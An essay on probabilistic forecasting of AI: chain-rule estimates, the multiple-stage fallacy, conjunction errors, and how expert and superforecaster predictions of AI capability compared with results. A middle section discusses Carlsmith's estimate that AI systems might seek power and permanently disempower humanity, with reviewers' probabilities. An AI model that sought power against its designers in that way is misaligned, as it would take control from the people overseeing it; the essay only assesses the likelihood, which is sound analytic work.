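| A year of better chips | Probably, because companies can buy more of the old ones | Yes, through better algorithms | Probably |
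| Growth in the largest training run | Yes | Yes | Yes, if 2025 is a guide |
| New money from investors | Slowly at best | Probably | Unclear |
| TSMC | No | Unclear | Unclear |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and most of their competitors. AI companies that look like separate causes of growth in compute nearly all depend on it, and nobody could replace its factories within two years. If they stopped production, AI would keep improving, because existing chips would still work and algorithms would still get better. But companies would compete for a fixed supply of chips, which could raise prices even for old AI models.

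Strictly, then, the claim that AI compute will keep growing isn't strongly determined, because it depends on TSMC continuing to produce chips. The claim can still be a good one. TSMC has kept producing through earthquakes, a drought and a pandemic, and a forecaster could reasonably give it a high probability of continuing for two more years. But the claim can't be more likely than that, however many AI companies are building data centers.

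## Putting a probability on a chain of steps

The TSMC example involves a single step, but many claims about AI depend on several. Such a claim is less likely than any one of its steps, and we find out how much less by multiplying their probabilities. Some people instead judge a story by how plausible each step sounds, which makes them too confident. Others multiply a long list of cautious guesses and get a probability that is far too low.

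### The chain rule and shared causes

The *chain rule* gives the probability that several events all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. With five steps at 0.8 each, the outcome has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so it will probably not happen even though each step is likely.

Often the links share a cause that we're unsure about. The *law of total probability* lets us work out the answer with and without that cause, H, and then combine the two:

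P(A) = P(H) × P(A | H) + P(not H) × P(A | not H)

Suppose all five links depend on whether AI progress stays fast, which has a probability of 0.5. Each link has a probability of 0.95 if it does and 0.65 if it doesn't, so the overall probability of each link is still 0.8. The whole chain has a probability of 0.77 with fast progress and 0.12 without it, for an average of 0.44. Treating the links as independent and multiplying the five 0.8s would give 0.33.

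The chain rule gives the same answer if we condition each link on the ones before it. The first link has a probability of 0.8. If it holds, progress is probably fast, so the probability of the second link rises to 0.83. The remaining links rise to 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, and the product of all five is about 0.44. Using 0.8 for every link would ignore the evidence from the earlier links.

Several alternative chains can also lead to the same outcome, which then fails to happen only if every chain fails. If *n* independent chains each have probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

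| | One route | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden condition | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Each route has its own hidden condition | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| All routes share one hidden condition | 0.44 | 0.65 |

Shared causes make a single chain more likely, but they make extra routes less useful because the routes tend to fail together. AI companies that all depend on TSMC are an example. In the bottom row, at least one route works 99% of the time if progress is fast, but only 31% of the time if it isn't.

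### When the steps are quantities

Forecasters often multiply quantities as well as probabilities. To estimate what businesses will spend on AI agents in 2028, someone might multiply the number of companies using them, the employees with access at each company, the tasks per employee and the price per task. Suppose each figure is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and double the estimate.

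Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. When errors are independent, their variances add, so the typical error in a sum of *n* logarithms is √n times the typical error in one. If each figure is uncertain by a factor of 2, the product of *n* figures is uncertain by a factor of 2^√n. With four figures, that factor is 4, so if the estimate is $100 billion, the true value has a two-thirds chance of being between $25 billion and $400 billion. With nine figures, the factor is 8 and the range is $12.5 billion to $800 billion.

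The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel. If all four errors had the same cause, they would go in the same direction, and the total would be uncertain by a factor of 2^4, or 16. Related errors can also offset each other. If tasks turn out cheaper than expected, companies will probably buy more of them, so total spending may be easier to forecast than the formula suggests.

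More detail helps only if we know the parts well enough. If we already know the total to within a factor of 3, we make the estimate worse by splitting it into four figures that are each known to within a factor of 2.

### How people misjudge combined events

Maya Bar-Hillel tested people's sense of these probabilities in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by having them choose between bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the bet on seven draws, although it wins 48% of the time and the bet on a single draw wins 50%.

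People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which only 10% were red, though that bet wins 52% of the time. They seem to have judged each series by the odds of its individual draws, so they overestimated the chance that every draw would succeed and underestimated the chance that at least one would. The wrong choice only slightly reduced their chance of winning because the bets were close, but the same habit can cause large errors with a longer chain.

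In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a similar test to people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second group's estimates were typically more than three times as high, even though the combined event can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

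The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, and some in the other group may not have thought of one. A long AI scenario can be persuasive in the same way, because each event explains the next.

People make the opposite mistake with alternatives. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone. The pattern fitted people averaging the two probabilities, and misunderstanding the word "or" didn't explain it. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.6. If A and B are independent, the probability that at least one happens is 0.93, and the probability that both happen is only 0.27. Mentioning a far-fetched second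 route to an outcome can therefore make the outcome seem less likely.

*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that when people had more experience with individual events, their estimates for combinations of those events followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. Memory aids that kept the individual probabilities in view reduced the overestimation, which is a good reason to write down each step and its probability. There is probably no standard correction for the overestimation, because people seem to combine probabilities in several different ways, according to *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981).

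Splitting a question into parts doesn't always improve the answer. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong published experiments in which 280 people estimated quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting helped when the quantity was extreme and people had little idea of its size. Otherwise it often made their estimates worse.

### AI forecasters on related questions

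AI forecasters also give inconsistent probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, along with related questions about the same events. The probabilities that something will happen and that it won't should add up to 100%, but GPT-5.1's total was typically off by about 22 percentage points. When a question had three or more possible outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur, the total was typically off by 47 points.

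Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts about an event, together with the reasoning behind them, and revise them. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Simply adjusting the numbers until they added up removed all of the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. A language model without this training also made the forecasts perfectly consistent but made their Brier score 4% worse, so consistency alone doesn't show that forecasts are accurate.

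These tests didn't include chains, where the forecaster has to estimate each link assuming the earlier ones held. For chains, a bigger worry is that AI models are too cautious. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that models hedge toward 50%, and might give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. If a model did that at every link of a five-link chain, it would give the whole chain an 8% chance when the true figure is 44%.

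Alur and colleagues corrected the hedging with a formula that pushes forecasts away from 50%. But when Yuan and colleagues tried a similar correction on their own forecaster, it made the Brier score 1.7% worse and some of the inconsistencies larger. So a correction needs to be tested on the forecaster it is meant for.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

People hedge in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI's dangers since the early 2000s, named the resulting error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone commits it by splitting an outcome into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying those probabilities, which makes the outcome look very unlikely.

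Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the best-known example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, for an overall chance of 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which he won.

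Trump's win alone doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable in August, but the implied 25% for the last two stages is stronger evidence of a mistake. If Trump had already passed four stages, he would clearly be a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and Silver should have estimated the last two stages on that assumption.

When we imagine being surprised, it is hard to change our minds as much as a real surprise would make us. Suppose the beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, each with a probability of one-third. The chance that the first hundred beans we draw are all blue is also one-third, because once we've seen one blue bean, we know the rest are blue. If we didn't change our minds after the first bean, we would multiply one-third by itself a hundred times and wrongly get practically zero.

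People's reluctance to use extreme probabilities also lowers the estimate. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 0.9 and a skeptic splits it into 24 steps. If the skeptic gives each step a probability of 0.95, which seems high, the product is only 0.29. For the product to be 0.9, the steps would need an average probability of about 0.996. Few people would assign a probability that high to a future event, especially if they have read about overconfidence.

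Silver's list also included a step that turned out to be optional. His last stage, "Endgame", was about a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand, so Silver shouldn't have counted it as a required step.

The chain rule is a theorem, and the errors come from the numbers and steps people put into it, so Yudkowsky went too far when he concluded that nobody should use the method. Jeff Kaufman defends it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used it to estimate whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He argues that listing the steps makes us think them through and helps us avoid the *planning fallacy*, the habit of expecting our plans to go better than they usually do. He also wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high a probability would make him sign up, so he had no reason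 to invent extra obstacles.

Refusing to split a claim also has a drawback. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to happen. For example, "AI will cause mass unemployment" is a short claim, but it has five links.

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog recently put the risk that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of five stages (90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%), and said explicitly that each probability assumed the earlier stages had happened. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that stating this assumption isn't enough. He argues that someone could just as well give humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving AI each year and get a 63% chance that AI kills everyone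 within a century.

Harms has a point about the two 30% figures, which are the chances that ordinary training fails to make AI safe and that more advanced methods then fail too. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than we thought, which makes the second failure more likely. Changing the three middle figures to 50%, 50% and 60% would raise the result from 2.6% to 11%. But this only shows that the estimate is sensitive to those figures, and the higher ones still need to be justified.

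### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power against their designers' intentions and permanently take control from humanity. The systems he considers are better than the best humans at some important tasks, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what power would allow them to do.

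Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review the report, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. It also paid Good Judgment to collect forecasts from 21 superforecasters. Carlsmith discusses those forecasts in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table gives the probability of each premise if the earlier ones are true.

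| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 25% | 77% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| 4. Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
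| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 20% | 95% |
| 6. That loss ruins humanity's long-term future | 95% | 40% | 50% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 44% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 65% |

Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His result ranged from about 1% with low estimates for the premises to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also considered adding a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising only premises 3 and 5, from 40% to 60% each, would be enough to give 12%.

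His 65% for the first premise looks low after five more years of rapid progress. Raising it to 95% and keeping his other estimates the same gives an overall probability of 7.5%. But if such systems arrive sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to make them safe, so his estimate for premise 3 should probably rise as well.

The overall estimates in the twelve public reviews ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about the later premises, just as the economists who doubted that rapid AI progress would bring rapid growth disagreed mostly about later links. The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, higher than Carlsmith's 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, against his 25%. Carlsmith changed his view only a little in response. He didn't find the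 written arguments very persuasive, doubted how far superforecasters' records carry over to such long-range questions, and saw premise 6 as partly a question of ethics.

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This gap may reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but it isn't clear evidence of it, because medians for different premises can come from different people and don't have to multiply to the group's overall median. Kokotajlo's figures are easier to interpret because they all come from one person. He may have hedged on the individual premises or included disasters that don't pass through all six.

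Nate Soares of MIRI makes the most detailed case against the method in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. His own off-the-cuff numbers gave a 77% chance of catastrophe with three steps and 69% with six.

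Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If the number of steps had made his first answer low, the shorter version should have given a higher one. This is only weak evidence, though, because he acknowledges that he wrote the shorter version after getting used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Soares proposes a better test, which is to write a chain for the *opposite* outcome. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and handle it competently. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. A reader who finds both chains reasonable would have to believe that the chance of catastrophe is both 5% and 77.5%, so at least one chain must contain bad numbers or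 steps that the outcome doesn't require. For example, humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare if the technical problem is very easy.

Carlsmith replies that some claims do need many separate things to happen. His example is winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill is in working out how many separate uncertainties a claim contains. If several steps share a cause, that cause should be its own premise. For Trump's nomination, it could have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner". For AI risk, he suggests how fast AI improves or how incompetently society responds. He doubts that the difficulty of making AI safe has much to do with when powerful AI arrives, but if the most worried researchers turn out to be right about one, we should trust them more about the other.

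The reviewers' answers fit this, since 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises are positively correlated. Reviewers who gave one premise in such a pair a higher probability tended to give the other a higher one too. The sample is tiny, and a correlation between people's opinions doesn't prove that the events are connected, but it does affect how we should combine the opinions.

Suppose we think Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are equally likely to be right. If we average their answers to each premise and then multiply, we get 8%. If we multiply each person's answers first and then average, we get 22%. The second method is correct here because if the early premises come true, Kokotajlo's view becomes more credible, and we should give his numbers more weight for the later ones. The 22% isn't a good estimate of the risk, since it depends on which two reviewers we picked, but the gap shows how much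 averaging premise by premise can understate the probability.

### Checking for both errors

We can apply the same approach to the forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2030. The numbers below are invented to show the method. We assume a 30% chance that AI progress is fast between now and 2030.

| Link | Fast progress | Slower progress | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do a large share of office work | 95% | 50% | 63.5% |
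| It does so reliably and cheaply | 85% | 50% | 60.5% |
| Employers use it widely | 60% | 30% | 39% |
| They cut staff instead of giving them better tools | 60% | 40% | 46% |
| People who lose out don't find other work | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| All five | 14.5% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Weighting the results in the two middle columns by 30% and 70% gives the right answer, 5%. Multiplying the averages gives only 2.5%. Almost nine-tenths of the 5% comes from the fast-progress case, so news about the speed of AI progress should change the forecast a lot.

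To catch overconfidence, we can guess the probability of the final outcome before multiplying the probabilities of the links, then work out how likely the links would have to be on average. If the guess is *P* and there are *n* links, the geometric mean of their probabilities has to be P^(1/n). For example, a guess of 30% for mass unemployment implies an average of 79% across five links. Anyone who doubts that employers will adopt AI quickly enough, or that most displaced workers will stay unemployed, should lower the guess.

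We should also check that the numbers can all be true together. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that employers use AI widely, an 80% chance that AI leads them to cut staff if they use it widely, and a 30% chance overall that AI leads them to cut staff. The first two figures imply at least a 40% chance of such cuts, so one of the three must change. *Naive probability* (2015) reports experiments in which people's estimates of two events, and of one given the other, broke the rules of probability in much this way.

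We can check for the multiple-stage fallacy by imagining that it is 2029 and the first four links have held, so millions of office workers have lost their jobs to AI within three years. We would probably then give more than a 36% chance that they can't find other work, because AI that can replace so many people so quickly could probably do many of the jobs they would otherwise move to. The 50% in the fast column may also be too low, since it should assume that the first four links have held, not just that AI progress is fast.

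We can also check our estimates by merging steps. For example, we could combine the first two into one question, whether AI can do a large share of office work at a competitive price, and estimate its probability afresh. If the result is far from the product of the two separate probabilities, we probably hedged on the individual steps or overlooked a difficulty when we considered them together.

Soares's test shows that unemployment can stay low without a long chain of events. One failed link in the forecast of mass unemployment is enough, such as employers adopting AI slowly. Mass unemployment needs more things to happen than its opposite does, so its fairly low probability isn't just a result of how we split the forecast into steps.

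Finally, we look for ways the prediction could come true that the chain leaves out. If the prediction is that unemployment will reach 10% by 2030, whatever the cause, an ordinary financial crisis could also make it true. If there is a 3% chance of this, independent of AI's effect on jobs, the probability rises from 5% to about 8%. Even a 5% chance could justify preparing for mass unemployment if the harm would be great enough, but a forecaster shouldn't raise the probability because of the harm.

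## Comparing the claim with past forecasts of AI capability

The first link in the unemployment forecast is that AI can do a large share of office work. This is a *capability forecast*, a forecast of what AI systems can do, usually measured on a test. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked to show how accurate they tend to be. Since 2022, most groups of forecasters have underestimated AI progress, sometimes by many years. But one large group was close in 2025, and some company leaders gave dates that were too early.

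### What forecasters expected in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the end of the century. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

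| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

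All four of these results came from better language models, so anyone who underestimated those models was likely to miss all four. The table is therefore better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

The experts seem to have understood AI better than the superforecasters did, but they also expected more progress in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So forecasters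 don't underestimate every new technology, and part of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from a general optimism about their own fields. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two naive forecasts, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors naive forecasts. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but not that it beat "the current trend continues".

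The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risks to trust, but participants who did well on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about disasters by 2100 than those who did badly. An AI expert's or superforecaster's accuracy on MATH scores is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust their views on human extinction. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

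### The expert panel since 2025

Forecasters in 2022 hadn't yet seen ChatGPT, which partly excuses their errors. The institute launched a new expert panel in June 2025, well after ChatGPT's release. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes regular surveys of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organizations, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

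One early question was about FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems of the kind that might take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. The median member of the public expected 50%. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

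Late in 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that GPT-5.2 earned this score by solving five of only 15 problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about one time in twenty, so luck could explain part of the result. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. Either figure is more than twice what the median expert expected for 2026.

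The panel also forecast METR's task time horizon, this time at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

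The experts' answers suggest that they expected progress to slow. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the median expert expected eight hours only by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which fits their own forecast for 2026 much better. (Since these are medians, the experts weren't necessarily contradicting themselves.)

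On average, members of the panel have since raised their expectations slightly. In the same survey, they again rated how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Participants disagreed a lot, with 15% raising their rating by more than a point and 11% lowering it by more than a point. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050.

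### Todd's explanation of his own errors

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype. He joined the expert panel that August. In October 2026 he compared his forecasts with the results and found he had been too cautious about most tests.

| Test | Median expert | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
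| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 | 23% by the end of 2026 | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Todd traces his errors to two main causes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would continue at that pace or return to its earlier, slower rate. He often made forecasts halfway between those two rates, and progress stayed on the faster trend. He also says he gave too little weight to the possibility that it would speed up further.

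When a forecaster can't tell which of two trends will hold, giving both numbers, with a probability for each, is more useful than choosing the middle. Epoch AI's index of AI capability had risen 6 points a year on the old trend and 14 on the new one. A forecast of 10 would be a reasonable way to limit the error whichever trend held, but it would probably be wrong, because progress is likely to be near 6 or near 14.

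Todd's other error was to greatly underestimate early gains on a hard test. When scores grow by a steady percentage, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%.

Scores can't keep doubling once they approach 100%, so it helps to use *odds*, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved:

odds = p / (1 − p)

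A score of 2% corresponds to odds of about 0.02, 50% to odds of 1, and 94% to odds of about 16. If the odds grow by the same factor every year, the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising fastest near 50%.

FrontierMath scores show how much a forecast can depend on the scale used to extrapolate. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025, so the odds of a correct answer grew roughly 34-fold. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would reach 89% by mid-September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Adding the same number of percentage points each month gives only 68%.

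Even with the better scale, a forecaster still had to decide whether OpenAI's o3 model was a one-time jump or part of the new trend, which was Todd's first problem. OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for o3 in December 2024. If we measure growth from that score instead of from 2%, the odds grew only about twofold in 2025, and the same method gives 54% for September 2026.

### The largest miss: mathematics

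In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future AI milestones. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

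AI took less than two years. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, using an unreleased model. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents solved it within 88 hours. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, sometimes break down under extreme conditions.

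Even specialists in the problem were surprised. Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that the AI used, told Scientific American, "We're a little bit in shock." The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics and notes that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

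Other forecasts had also been low:

- On the institute's panel, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. For 2030, the median was about 20%.
- On Metaculus, isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked who would get there first. Late in 2025, forecasters gave AI a 38% chance.
- Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035, though from only 17 forecasters.
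- In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.
- Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027.

Some of these forecasts will score better than they deserve because of how the questions define a solution. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, and the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, says he gave 2027 a 2% chance because these requirements almost ruled it out.

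A proof from September 2026 can't meet the two-year rule before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% forecast will probably earn a nearly perfect Brier score. The forecast would still have misled anyone who wanted to know when AI would be able to solve such a problem. Even 2030 is uncertain under these rules, because the Poincaré conjecture took seven years to go from publication to the prize. The Metaculus question about dates also requires the AI to have worked independently, so a proof that mathematicians helped produce may not count. The December 2024 survey was much more clearly wrong, because a two-year wait can't explain a 28-year error.

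Mayland's reasoning also shows why the usual methods worked badly here. He looked for a base rate and noted that the problems were about 100 years old on average and only one had been solved. That is a good guide to how quickly human mathematicians solve them, but little help in predicting how a new kind of problem solver will do. He allowed for this by giving a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median, and he thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

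The strongest influence on him was a statement early in 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was roughly right about the date, but another company solved the problem. A forecast that *some* leading AI company would solve one could have come true in more ways than a forecast about DeepMind.

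Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. He treated originality as a separate link, which was reasonable in 2025. There was still little evidence of originality in the spring of 2026. Metaculus asked how many problems on a list of unsolved ones AI would have solved by 1 May. Forecasters gave about a 63% chance to one or none, which proved correct, 29% to exactly two, and 8% to more than two. Four months later, AI solved Navier–Stokes, and by October, Todd writes, it had solved hundreds more important open problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

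Mathematics may be a poor guide to other capabilities, though, because its checkable answers suit reinforcement learning unusually well. The errors in mathematics forecasts don't show that forecasts about negotiating a contract or managing a team are too low by a similar amount.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results.

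| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

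These forecasts were good, given how much scores on the tests rose in a year. The forecasters' uncertainty was about right too. The ranges they meant to contain the answer 80% of the time did so between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the test, and about 81% of the time on average.

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score of 24% had already passed the median of the earlier forecasts, a year ahead of time. People who answered after the announcement tended to guess somewhat too high. The combined median was almost exactly right partly because the low earlier forecasts and the high later ones offset each other.

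On Cybench, some forecasters didn't look at the trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking skill. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters had sensible reasons for expecting higher scores than models achieved. Companies cared about the test, reasoning models were well suited to it, and scores often climb quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds it puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%.

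The same people did less well at predicting how dangerous OpenAI would judge its own models to be. They gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise a level, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Many had argued that AI wouldn't invent truly new weapons, which was right as far as Epoch AI knows. But the weapons rating could also rise if AI gave useful help to people with basic training, and they underestimated how soon it would.

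Older evidence is mixed on whether forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy analyzed an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back from 2023 at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged that overall the scientists had got the pace "just right".

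Company leaders have erred in the other direction. Besides Amodei's prediction about code, AI Forecast Ledger marks two others for 2025 as missed: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Of its five settled predictions, only the one about an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, so this isn't a fair sample of what company leaders say.

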